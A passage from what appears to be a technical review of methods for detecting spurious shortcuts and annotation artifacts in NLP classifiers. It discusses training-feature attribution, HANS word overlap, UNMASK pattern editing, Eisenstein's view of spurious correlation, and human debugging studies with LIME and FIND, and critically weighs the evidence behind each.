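They first tested the method on a known lexical artifact, the ratings in IMDB reviews. They trained a classifier on 5,000 reviews and explained its predictions for 100 more, each containing a rating. Hits@5 is the percentage of these 100 reviews for which a number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-ranked tokens. For the TFA methods that score words, the ranked tokens came from the top and bottom tenth of the training reviews.

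The table also includes results on HANS, measured by how often the top-ranked word in an influential training pair appears in both the premise and the hypothesis.

| Method | IMDB, Hits@5 (%) | HANS, shared top word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| PMI | 20.0 | – |
| z-statistic | 0.0 | – |
| Gradient | 64.0 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 78.0 | – |
| Relative influence alone | 0.0 | 32.0 |
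| **TFA with Euclidean similarity** | | |
| and gradient | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| and integrated gradients | 53.0 | 80.9 |
| and logistic regression | 99.0 | – |
| **TFA with relative influence** | | |
| and gradient | 98.0 | 37.9 |
| and integrated gradients | 78.0 | 39.5 |
| and logistic regression | 48.0 | – |

Relative influence alone never found the rating, which isn't surprising because it ranks whole reviews. The best combinations listed a number for nearly every review. The logistic regression, which doesn't use token attribution, scored highest.

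The comparison is less favorable to TFA than the table suggests. Although every review contained a rating, the classifier often didn't depend on it. Deleting the rating flipped 9 percent of the predictions, and even replacing it with the opposite extreme, 1 or 10, flipped only 38 percent. Integrated gradients left the rating out of the top five for 22 reviews, which was correct if other words decided those predictions. The flips don't show which reviews these were, because a prediction can be influenced by a rating without flipping. But relative influence with gradients listed a number for 98 reviews, including at least 60 of the 62 where even the extreme replacement didn't flip the prediction.

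TFA might list numbers for any film review, since its list draws on 1,000 of the training reviews. Testing reviews without ratings would have shown whether it does, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues report no such control. Integrated gradients scored only the words of one review, so a fairer test would have pooled its scores over many reviews too.

PMI's score of 20 isn't comparable with the others, because PMI produces one list for the whole dataset. The score means that one of the top five tokens on that list was a number. Under the rule for the other methods, the list would have counted as a hit for every review. The z-statistic of Gardner and colleagues also ranked rating tokens among its top ten. Pezeshkpour and colleagues caution against comparing TFA directly with these two methods, because TFA had the advantage of test reviews chosen to contain the artifact.

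Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With 100 reviews, a score near 80 has a standard error of about 4 points, so one combination's 84 isn't clearly better than the 78 for integrated gradients. The plain gradient's 64 may partly reflect how the researchers combined each token's slopes, a setting that made a large difference in the planted-token tests.

### Finding word overlap

HANS shows most clearly what TFA can add. One pair has the premise "The banker is in a tall building" and the hypothesis "the banker is tall". Every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so an attribution method that highlights words in the hypothesis can't show that the overlap matters.

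Training pairs contain both words that the premise and hypothesis share and words that they don't. One influential pair had the premise "The red oak tree" and the hypothesis "Red oak yeah". If the highlights fall on "red" and "oak" but not on "yeah", the reader can see that the highlighted words are the shared ones. A word picked at random from the training pairs was shared only 16.7 percent of the time, so a method can do much better than chance at highlighting shared words.

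Euclidean similarity with integrated gradients reached 80.9 percent. But adding word scores to relative influence raised it only from 32.0 percent to 37.9 or 39.5 percent. The paper gives no figure for Euclidean similarity alone, so we can't tell directly how much the word scores added to it. In the 2021 comparison, the two methods retrieved training pairs with almost the same overlap, which suggests that much of the gap between them comes from the word scores.

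The best method on HANS was one of the weaker ones on IMDB, where it found the rating for only 53 percent of the reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used relative influence with gradients in the rest of their study, although it did poorly on HANS. A developer wouldn't know which combination to choose without knowing what kind of artifact to expect.

Comparing shared and unshared words doesn't require tracing predictions to training examples, because ordinary MultiNLI validation pairs contain both. A developer could apply integrated gradients to the pairs that the classifier labels as entailment and check whether shared words get higher scores. Pezeshkpour and colleagues didn't include this comparison, so their results don't separate the benefit of influential examples from the benefit of more varied text.

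Word overlap is also easy to compute once someone thinks of it. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model read training examples without their labels and propose patterns as short programs that return true or false. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data, then edited texts to remove each pattern and checked whether the classifier's probabilities changed. They rediscovered word overlap in MultiNLI without using influence scores, and confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten patterns they tested and RoBERTa used six.

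### Unknown artifacts in toxic tweets and yes-or-no questions

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for artifacts they hadn't specified in advance. They trained a classifier on 5,000 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Earlier research had found that such classifiers give higher toxicity scores to posts in African-American English, and the team wanted to find the cause.

Reading the influential tweets revealed nothing obviously wrong. They then pooled word scores over the misclassified tweets, leaving out words from a hate-speech lexicon. Token attribution pointed to a period, a colon, "&", "@", "you" and "the". TFA pointed to "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". To check these tokens, they replaced each one with a mask token and counted how many predictions flipped:

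| Token | Found by | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| "white" | TFA | 33.3% |
| "you" | Both | 13.6% |
| "the" | Token attribution | 12.7% |
| "is" | TFA | 12.5% |
| Period | Token attribution | 12.1% |
| Colon | Token attribution | 11.1% |
| "@" | Both | 10.5% |
| "!" | TFA | 7.6% |
| "&" | Token attribution | 7.1% |
| "trash" | TFA | 5.0% |
| Random token | – | 1.8% |

The masking results are good evidence that the classifier uses these tokens, but they don't show that TFA is better at finding them. The average flip rate is 11.2 percent for the six tokens from token attribution and 13.8 percent for the six from TFA, but the TFA average falls to 9.8 percent without "white". PMI and the z-statistic also ranked some of the same tokens highly.

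Some of these tokens may not be artifacts. "White trash" is an insult, so there is some reason for a classifier to use its words, and "you" may help to show that an insult is aimed at someone. The punctuation marks are more likely to be artifacts. None of the listed tokens is an obvious marker of African-American English, so the original question about dialect remains open.

The second search used BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. When the classifier got a test question wrong, the most influential training examples often had the same form as that question. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training question was "Is thai basil the same as sweet basil?". Pezeshkpour and colleagues then ran the logistic regression on test questions containing "same". For half of them, "same" was among the ten words most strongly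 associated with influence.

They checked the pattern by rewording the questions. The wording "Is X and Y the same?" keeps the original meaning, so no answers should change, but 10 percent did. The wording "Is X different from Y?" reverses the meaning, so every answer should change, but only 23 percent did.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues infer that the classifier might use the form of the question but not its meaning. The results are at least as consistent with a classifier that makes little use of the comparison. If the exact form decided the answer, both rewordings should have had large effects, but most answers stayed the same after either one. The classifier may have relied on the topic or the passage instead. The paper also notes that this question form isn't associated with a particular answer in the data, so it doesn't meet the paper's own definition of an artifact. The influential examples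 helped the researchers find a real failure, but its cause remains unclear.

In a small user study in the same paper, people identified planted artifacts more often with TFA than with the other methods.

### Repairing a classifier with influential examples

In *HILDIF*, Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) used influential examples to weaken the word-overlap shortcut. For each of five validation pairs, they retrieved the 10 or 20 training pairs that should most reduce the classifier's loss. A user rated from 1 to 5 how similar each training pair was to the validation pair, where "similar" meant that they shared the same kind of artifact. For every point of the rating, a program made ten new versions of the training pair, using synonyms and translation into another language and back. The researchers then trained BERT further on these versions.

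The table shows accuracy on the HANS pairs that are not entailments, with 20 training pairs per validation pair. HANS has three kinds of pair, in which the hypothesis is a rearrangement of words from the premise, an unbroken stretch of it, or a complete grammatical unit of it, such as a clause.

| Procedure | Rearranged words | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1.0% | 1.3% | 5.7% |
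| Random validation pairs, with user ratings | 2.1% | 4.2% | 19.2% |
| Chosen validation pairs, no user ratings | 3.8% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Chosen validation pairs, with user ratings | 20.8% | 18.8% | 41.6% |

The full procedure helped considerably, but accuracy was still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on entailed pairs fell by 1 to 8 points, while accuracy on MultiNLI stayed close to the original.

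These gains depended on already knowing the problem. Zylberajch and colleagues chose validation pairs that contained the overlap or unbroken-stretch pattern, and most of the benefit disappeared when they used random pairs. The only user was an expert who knew what to look for. A program that measures word overlap might have assigned similar ratings, or found suitable training pairs without influence functions, but they didn't compare their procedure with one.

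### When the cue is missing from the input

Tracing has a clearer advantage over highlighting when the absence of a cue causes a classifier's mistake, because the input then has no cue to highlight.

Bacha and George demonstrated this with images. They added a red square to the training images of sheep but not to those of cows, and left the test images unchanged. The classifier learned to associate the square with sheep and often labeled sheep without it as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of the input image, mostly marked the sheep, while TFA marked the red square in an influential training image. The square's share of the scores also rose as the researchers added it to more training images and the classifier relied on it more.

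The same could happen with text. A classifier that relies on "10/10" to recognize praise might misjudge a positive review without a rating, and highlighting the words of that review wouldn't show why. The experiments on IMDB didn't cover this case, because every test review contained a rating.

Bacha and George also tested whether the highlighted parts of a training image matter. They kept the top 20 percent of its pixels, blanked out the rest and trained the classifier on the result for one step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, but it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20 percent instead. A similar test on text could keep only the highlighted words of an influential example. This would be more informative than checking whether those words look like a known artifact.

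Other recent work traces biases to training examples or periods of training, without highlighting words. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) planted two biases, toward longer responses and toward flattery, in data where people choose the better of two chatbot responses. Influence functions detected the biased examples better than all the baselines, but they needed a validation set built for the purpose. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) divided training into ten stages and estimated how each stage affected classifiers, including one trained on online comments. This can help developers find when a classifier picked up a false cue, but they still have to identify the cue.

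Researchers now score individual tokens in language models' training documents. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compares each training token's log-probability under two updated versions of the model and treats a large difference as a sign of influence. In one example, the method highlighted the phrase "centered on the city of Rome". *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) provides a stricter test by teaching models invented facts, so only the documents that state those facts can be their sources. It found that combining the scores of a document's highest-scoring tokens made those sources easier to identify.

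Neither paper tests shortcuts in text classifiers, but researchers could do so by adapting the idea of invented facts. They could plant a cue in a known set of training texts, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and then measure how often TFA highlights it, both for inputs that contain the cue and for inputs misclassified because they lack it.

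## How can a shortcut be told apart from a word that should matter?

Token attribution measures how much a word affects a prediction, not whether it should. If a sentiment classifier relies on both "terrific" and "Spielberg", a faithful method will give both words high scores. A more accurate method wouldn't help, because the words differ in meaning, not in how the classifier uses them. A developer needs other evidence to decide which is a shortcut.

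In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a simple classifier, with one weight per word, on sentences from film reviews. The words with large positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "Spielberg" and "animated". The name of Steven Seagal, an actor in martial-arts films, had a larger negative weight than "failure".

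They call a word's correlation with a label genuine if, all else being equal, people would expect the word to help determine the label. To estimate this from data, they matched each sentence containing the word with the most similar context that lacked it, then compared the labels:

τ(w) = (1/N) · Σ (y − y*)

Here y is the label of a sentence with the word (1 for positive, −1 for negative), y* is the label of its match, and N is the number of such sentences. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" was positive and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", was negative, so this pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". A positive sentence about "the direction of spielberg" matched a positive one about "the direction of kevin", so this pair adds 0 to the sum for "spielberg".

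Many matches are poor. Wang and Culotta therefore combined τ with measures of match quality in a second classifier, which they trained on 200 to 300 words that people had labeled as genuine or spurious. Its AUC was between 0.66 and 0.82 on four datasets, which is good enough to rank suspect words, but someone still has to check them.

### Comparing two corpora

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to do without hand-labeled words. Their method has three steps:

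1. Find the important words. For each text, they take the attention that BERT's last layer gives each word when it computes the vector used for the prediction. They multiply this by the predicted probability, make it negative if the prediction is negative, and average over all texts.
2. Compare two corpora. They run the same classifier on a second corpus, scale both sets of scores to between 0 and 1, and subtract. "Spielberg" may be important in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews, while "terrific" should be important in both.
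3. Replace the remaining words with synonyms or related names, and measure how much the accuracy changes. Words such as "delicious" survive the second step because they belong to one kind of review. The researchers assume that a classifier will treat a synonym of "delicious" in the same way, but will react differently when "Lee" replaces "Spielberg". They discard words where the accuracy barely changes.

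Averages favor rare words, as explained earlier, so the score in the first step includes a penalty:

score(w) = log I(w) − λ / log(1 + c(w))

I(w) is the word's average divided by the sum of all the averages, c(w) is the number of times the word occurs, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Raising λ from 4 to 10 replaced 44 percent of the top 50 words. Another problem is that the logarithm isn't defined for negative numbers, so the formula as written can't score both words with positive averages and words with negative averages. The paper's examples of important words include no clearly negative ones.

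Annotators then judged the words on each list. The table shows precision, the share of the listed words that they accepted as shortcuts:

| Dataset | Top 10, step 1 | Top 10, step 2 | Top 10, step 3 | Top 50, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Yelp (mostly restaurants) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For film and restaurant reviews, attention alone found almost only words that should matter, such as "terrific" and "Excellent", and the later steps removed many of them. For kitchen product reviews, comparison with a second corpus of electronics reviews was enough to bring precision to 1.00.

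However, these figures don't show that the classifier relied on the words. The annotators answered the question "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence", and a word counted as a shortcut if they answered no. "Utensils" would count even if the classifier ignored it. Ten random nouns from kitchen reviews would probably score close to 1.00 too, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. The annotators agreed fairly well with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.72), but they were judging whether the words determine sentiment, not whether BERT relied on them.

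The first and third steps do depend on the classifier, so the listed words probably have some influence. But attention is weak evidence of reliance, as the beer-review experiment with planted articles showed. The synonym test also has problems. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive, but the new sentence contains "keep loaf I made fresh", so the classifier may have reacted to the bad grammar. The test can also miss a real shortcut if the synonyms are shortcuts too. For example, a classifier that treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction may well do the same with "no one".

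Replacing attention with integrated gradients made little difference. For the top ten words, precision fell from 0.40 to 0.30 on SST-2 and from 0.60 to 0.50 on Yelp, a difference of one word on each dataset. For the top 50, integrated gradients got one more word right on SST-2 and two more on Yelp. Wang and colleagues didn't try the L2 norm of the gradient, which did best on planted tokens in BERT.

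A test with gendered words gives better evidence, because the researchers had a list of cues to look for. The classifier had to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies. The dataset's makers had kept only about a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, so gender predicted the occupation. Six of the method's top ten words ("ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he" and "his") were on a list of 12 gendered words, for a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.50. Nine of the 12 were in the top 50. When the researchers masked the identified shortcuts in the test biographies, accuracy fell from 97.5 to 94.8 percent, so the classifier used them but had plenty of other evidence.

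Ravuru and Srivastava criticize comparing corpora because the method assumes that at least one corpus lacks the shortcut. This assumption is often false for artifacts that come from how people wrote a dataset. For example, SNLI and MultiNLI used nearly the same instructions, so "nobody" would probably be important in both, and the method would treat it as a word that should matter.

### Editing a pattern out of the text

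Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, tests patterns that a language model has written as short programs, and doesn't use attribution. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 MultiNLI pairs. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172, and the statistical filter selected ten.

The filter uses the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a label with and without the pattern:

OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

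Here p is the share of pairs with the pattern that have the label, and q is the share of pairs without the pattern that have the label. Among pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, 53 percent were contradictions, compared with about 28 percent of the rest, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.9. A pattern needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 to pass.

The next stage is a quick check of the classifier on pairs that contain the pattern but lack the label the pattern predicts, such as entailed pairs with "not". If the classifier wrongly predicts contradiction more often for these than for similar pairs without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the editing test.

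For that test, GPT-4o rewrites the pair to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The pattern's program confirms that it is gone, and a second language model checks the label. The effect of each edit is

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant. The table shows six of the ten patterns, with the average change for BERT:

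| Pattern | Predicted label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "There" or "is" in premise, "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
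| "All" in one sentence, "never" in the other | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" in premise, "never" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

(The programs for the last three patterns also accept a few similar words.)

The test confirmed the same six patterns for both classifiers and three more for BERT alone. It didn't confirm the pattern with the highest odds ratio for either classifier, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it.

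That conclusion is reasonable in general, but this pattern is poor evidence for it. The test had only 27 edited pairs. The average change of −7.4 points was almost the same as for negation words, which passed with 421 pairs. Measured in standard deviations, the effect on BERT was slightly larger for the pattern that failed (0.32) than for negation words (0.28). The researchers estimate that a test of this size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa has better support, at least for "is" with "no", where RoBERTa's test statistic was close to zero.

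The confirmed effects may also be overestimated. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits and found five that arguably changed the correct label, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". Suppose a tenth of the edits turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a good classifier's probability of contradiction then falls by 80 points. The average would fall by 8 points even if the classifier used no shortcut, as much as the measured effect of negation words. Control edits of about the same size that left the pattern in place would help separate these explanations.

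An edit may also remove a pattern's words but keep its meaning. In one contradictory hypothesis, neither kind of temple in Nepal used the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". UNMASK's program for negation looks for "no", "not" and "can't", but not for "cannot", so the edit passed its check. The edit also removed four patterns at once, and each was credited with the whole change in probability. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are therefore upper limits on the effect of each pattern. They also note that an edit can't hold everything else in a sentence fixed, and that UNMASK can't find shortcuts in topic or style that no short program can express.

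### A comparison with word counts

For toxicity, Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK with PMI on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. Six of UNMASK's ten patterns contained identity words, and together they covered six of the eight identities annotated in the dataset, missing only "male" and "female".

They then used each list to balance the data for retraining BERT's last layer, and measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups (toxic and non-toxic comments about each identity). Accuracy was 59.0 percent before retraining, 64.8 percent with the PMI words and 71.8 percent with UNMASK's patterns. Passing the PMI words through UNMASK's statistical filter gave 68.2 percent, so part of the gain came from the filter. With a different retraining method, the PMI words gave 69.3 percent and UNMASK's patterns 66.0 percent, so the accuracy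 results don't settle which list is better.

UNMASK's advantage is clearer in the lists themselves, since a developer looking for unfair treatment of identity words would learn nothing from a list of ten insults. But GPT-4o's training data probably included published work on bias in toxicity detectors, and on negation and word overlap in MultiNLI, so its success with these well-known cases doesn't show that it would propose a pattern nobody has written about.

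UNMASK's list also includes derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points, the largest effect of all. Most people would want a toxicity classifier to use these words, so the editing test can show that a classifier relies on a pattern, but not whether the pattern is an artifact.

### What makes a correlation spurious?

Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this puts very different words in the same category. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict positive reviews. It is easy to imagine a reviewer who dislikes pizza, but hard to imagine one who uses "amazing" as a criticism. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" also leaves the label the same, while changing it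 to "the pizza was greasy" reverses the label.

Eisenstein uses a toy language to show that a word's correlation with the label and its effect on the label are separate matters. Each sentence has a subject, a verb that is either plain ("is") or negated ("isn't"), and an adjective. Let b₊ be the share of positive sentences that use a plain verb and a positive adjective, such as "is delicious". The other positive sentences negate a negative adjective, as in "isn't disappointing". Let b₋ be the share of negative sentences that use a plain verb and a negative adjective. If the two labels are equally common,

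p(positive | positive adjective) = b₊ / (b₊ + 1 − b₋)

When both shares are 0.9, a positive adjective means a 90 percent chance of a positive label. The verb and the adjective would each carry no information by itself only if both shares were 0.5. People would then have to praise their food with "isn't disappointing" as often as with "is delicious". Even then, replacing the adjective with its opposite would reverse the label every time.

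A word can therefore predict the label without affecting it, like "pizza", or affect the label without predicting it. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change the correct answer. No statistic computed from the labels can identify these words, so someone who knows the task has to do it. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes a related problem with balancing training data to remove correlations, arguing that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations behind and too much discards meaningful information.

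Negation is still difficult to handle under Eisenstein's approach. Replacing "is" with "isn't" reverses the label just as surely as replacing the adjective, so there is no more reason to call negation spurious than "delicious".

Joshi and colleagues handle such words with two probabilities. The probability of necessity applies to texts that contain the word and have a given label. It is the chance that the right label would change if another suitable word took its place. The probability of sufficiency applies to texts that lack the word and have a different label. It is the chance that putting the word in would produce the given label. "Spielberg" scores low on both, while "not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. The table applies their scheme to "worst" as well:

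| Word | Would replacing it change the right label? | Would adding it produce the label? | What a good classifier should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" in a film review | Almost never | Almost never | Give the same prediction for any director |
| "not" in a hypothesis | Often | Not reliably | Use the word together with the premise |
| "worst" in a review | Often | Not reliably | Use the word together with the rest of the review |

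To test a name, a developer can simply swap it and see whether the prediction changes. To test "not", the developer has to change the context instead, which can cause other errors, as explained earlier. Joshi and colleagues show how much these errors can matter, using two sets of non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. RoBERTa got 93.6 percent right on pairs from MultiNLI but only 56.2 percent on pairs from HANS, many of which depend on unfamiliar grammar. Some of the errors on HANS may therefore come from trouble with the grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

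The distinction also matters when repairing a classifier, because deleting every suspected shortcut can damage it if some of them are words it needs. When Joshi and colleagues removed information about word overlap from RoBERTa's internal vectors, accuracy fell sharply on non-entailed pairs with high overlap. When they removed information about a planted "!!", which had no bearing on the label, accuracy hardly changed.

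### Is "worst" a shortcut?

Two studies seem to disagree about sentiment words. Haraguchi and colleagues count "worst" as a shortcut, while Ravuru and Srivastava found no exploited sentiment words in BERT classifiers trained on SST-2 and IMDB. UNMASK's filter selected ten patterns for each dataset, such as "bad", "worst" or "terrible" in a negative review. Only five patterns for SST-2 and eight for IMDB had enough examples for the editing test, and none passed. Removing the words changed the predicted probability on average by 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDB.

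Ravuru and Srivastava give two explanations. One is that sentiment words express what the classifier should measure, while negation is logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. Joshi and colleagues' examples contradict the claim about negation, since removing "not" from a hypothesis can change the right label. The other explanation is that the classifiers have learned to ignore these words. This is hard to believe, because accuracy fell from 92.1 to 72.2 percent when the researchers erased the directions in BERT's internal vectors that correspond to the IMDB patterns.

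A simpler explanation is that the two studies tested different things. UNMASK removes the word but keeps the sentiment. If "The worst film of the year, dull and badly acted" becomes "The film is dull and badly acted", a classifier can still tell from "dull" and "badly" that the review is negative. An unchanged prediction shows that the classifier didn't need "worst", but it may still have used the word. IMDB reviews average more than 200 words, so most contain plenty of other evidence.

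Haraguchi and colleagues kept the word and looked for texts that contained it but had a different sentiment. Their classifier labeled 97.5 percent of the Amazon reviews containing "worst" as negative, including many mixed ones. It would probably mislabel a review such as "The worst packaging I've ever seen, but the lamp works perfectly." A classifier that treats any strongly negative word as decisive would pass UNMASK's editing test but fail this one.

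UNMASK's own quick check also suggests that the classifier gives sentiment words too much weight. The eight IMDB patterns had passed this check, meaning that the classifier made the expected mistake more often when the words appeared in reviews with the opposite label. Those reviews may simply be harder to classify. But if the classifier does give sentiment words too much weight, "worst" can be a shortcut even though it isn't an annotation artifact.

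UNMASK's editing test lets a developer check disputed words such as "not" without first deciding what counts as spurious. If an edit preserves the meaning and the correct label, a large change in the prediction is a fault whether or not the word is relevant. However, she needs edits that keep the label, and she may miss a classifier that relies too heavily on several interchangeable words.

### Does attribution help to choose which words to edit?

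Edits take time to write and check, so attribution would be useful if it pointed to the words most worth editing. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested whether it does. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, then checks whether the output stays the same, so it doesn't require a labeled answer for each new text.

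The researchers used film reviews, news articles and GitHub software issues, with four classifiers built on DistilBERT, BART and two 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. To choose which word to edit, they masked each word in turn and picked the one whose masking lowered the classifier's output most. A language model then removed or weakened that word, for example by changing "superb" to "good". In other edits, it inserted a distracting word. Software rejected edits that changed the meaning too much or made the text unnatural.

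The table shows how many edits changed the prediction and passed these checks, averaged over the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier:

| Edit by the language model | Word chosen by attribution | Word chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or weaken a word | 4.63% | 3.91% |
| Insert a distracting word | 2.76% | 2.67% |

Attribution increased the yield of the first kind of edit by about 18 percent, a small but statistically significant gain, and made no clear difference to the second. The abstract reports a much larger advantage, 2.3 times as many failures as "heuristic mutation strategies". That figure appears to compare the language model's edits (3.70 percent on average) with simple rules such as deleting a word or inserting one at random (1.61 percent). More of the advantage therefore comes from better rewriting than from attribution.

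Some of the failures may not be mistakes by the classifier. In the paper's example of an inserted word, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which a reader could reasonably consider negative. When people checked a sample of edits, they judged 74 percent of those that removed or weakened a word to be both fluent and faithful to the original label, compared with 41 percent of those that inserted a word. The software filter removes many bad edits, but Chen and Besenk call the remaining cases candidate failures.

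Someone still has to sort the words behind the failures by hand into shortcuts and words that should matter. Deleting "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. The agency's name doesn't determine what an article is about, so this looks like a shortcut similar to "Spielberg". BART often misclassified GitHub issues after an edit removed the word "bug", even when the text still described an error. "Bug" is good evidence that someone is reporting a bug, so the classifier's fault was failing to recognize the report without it.

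## Can people find an unknown shortcut from highlighted words?

A high attribution score is useful only if someone sees the word and realizes that the classifier shouldn't depend on it. In experiments on text, people were good at discarding words irrelevant to the task but much worse at finding particular planted words, even when they knew that some words were planted. None of these experiments tested whether people notice planted words without being told to look for a fault.

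### Removing words from a newsgroup classifier

The claim that highlighted words help people debug text classifiers comes largely from Ribeiro and colleagues. Their newsgroup classifier relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". To test it outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the unhelpful words by hand.

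| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would pick the wrong classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers explanations from both classifiers side by side, for six posts with six words per explanation, and asked which would do better in the real world. The workers were good at picking the one trained on cleaned data. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that deletes words until the prediction changes. They also did better when a program chose posts that together covered many important words than when the posts were picked at random.

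*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) proposes a similar comparison for testing explanation methods in general. Both classifiers must predict the same class, so people can judge them only by the highlights. But developers usually don't have a better classifier to compare theirs with.

In the next experiment, ten workers saw only the original classifier. Each read ten posts with ten highlighted words apiece and marked the words to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker, without the words that worker had marked, and showed each new version to five more people. A third round produced 250 classifiers. Each one took just under 11 minutes of human work, and accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers had never seen those pages. When the program chose the posts, the workers removed about 200 words on average,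 and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of those words.

This shows that people with no training in machine learning can improve a classifier. But they only had to cross out words that had nothing to do with religion, not work out what was wrong with the classifier. Such words are easy to pick out when they are like "Host", but it would be much harder to judge "not" in an inference pair. The experiment also had no group that crossed out words from a list based on word counts, so we don't know how much LIME contributed. A word count would also have found "Posting", which appeared almost only in atheism posts. People could even have come across it by reading, since it appeared in 22 percent of posts and a random sample of ten would have about a 92 percent chance of including it.

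Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users with a program. They added ten artificial features to the data, and the program marked each one as untrustworthy as soon as it appeared in an explanation. The simulation tests whether explanations contain these features, but it assumes that a person would recognize them as false cues.

### Disabling parts of a classifier

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) had people judge a whole classifier instead of single predictions. Their convolutional network detected short phrases and summarized each text as 30 numbers, called features. For each feature, they made a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it most. Ten Mechanical Turk workers chose the class that the cloud fit, or answered that it could be either. If the majority didn't choose the class that the network used the feature for, the researchers disabled the feature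 and retrained the output layer.

They trained the network on newsgroup posts and tested it on the same web pages about religion. On average, the workers' votes disabled about 14 of the 30 features. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. The gain was largest for atheism, where many of the prominent words were people's names, such as "Keith" and "Schneider".

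Of the text experiments, this one comes closest to removing an unsuspected cue. The workers could reject a word cloud of names without knowing that names were the problem. However, the main comparison is with the original network rather than one with 14 features removed at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the workers' judgment.

The workers did worse when a cue appeared alongside words that mattered. In two further tasks, the researchers told them not to treat gendered words as evidence for a class. One network classified short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses. The workers' votes reduced its gender bias, measured by how far the error rates for each gender differ from the overall rate. The score fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives.

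The other network detected abusive posts, and here the votes increased the bias. The workers had left on features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. When one annotator disabled every feature that involved gendered words (18 of the 30 on average), most of the bias measures improved, but the F1 score fell by 4 percent on the original dataset and 1 percent on a second one. Highlighted words could cause the same problem, because a reader who sees both "girls" and "terrible" highlighted may decide that the prediction is reasonable and stop checking.

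Larger classifiers would also take far more work. BERT has 768 features before its output layer, so Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling whole attention heads instead of individual features. They add that the method would need changes for natural language inference, because a feature may capture a relationship between two texts.

### Searching for planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a more direct test by planting three kinds of cue in film reviews:

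- **Adjectives.** They inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "bizarre", into positive reviews.
- **First names.** They replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six common first names.
- **Pronouns.** They removed female pronouns from positive reviews and male pronouns from negative ones.

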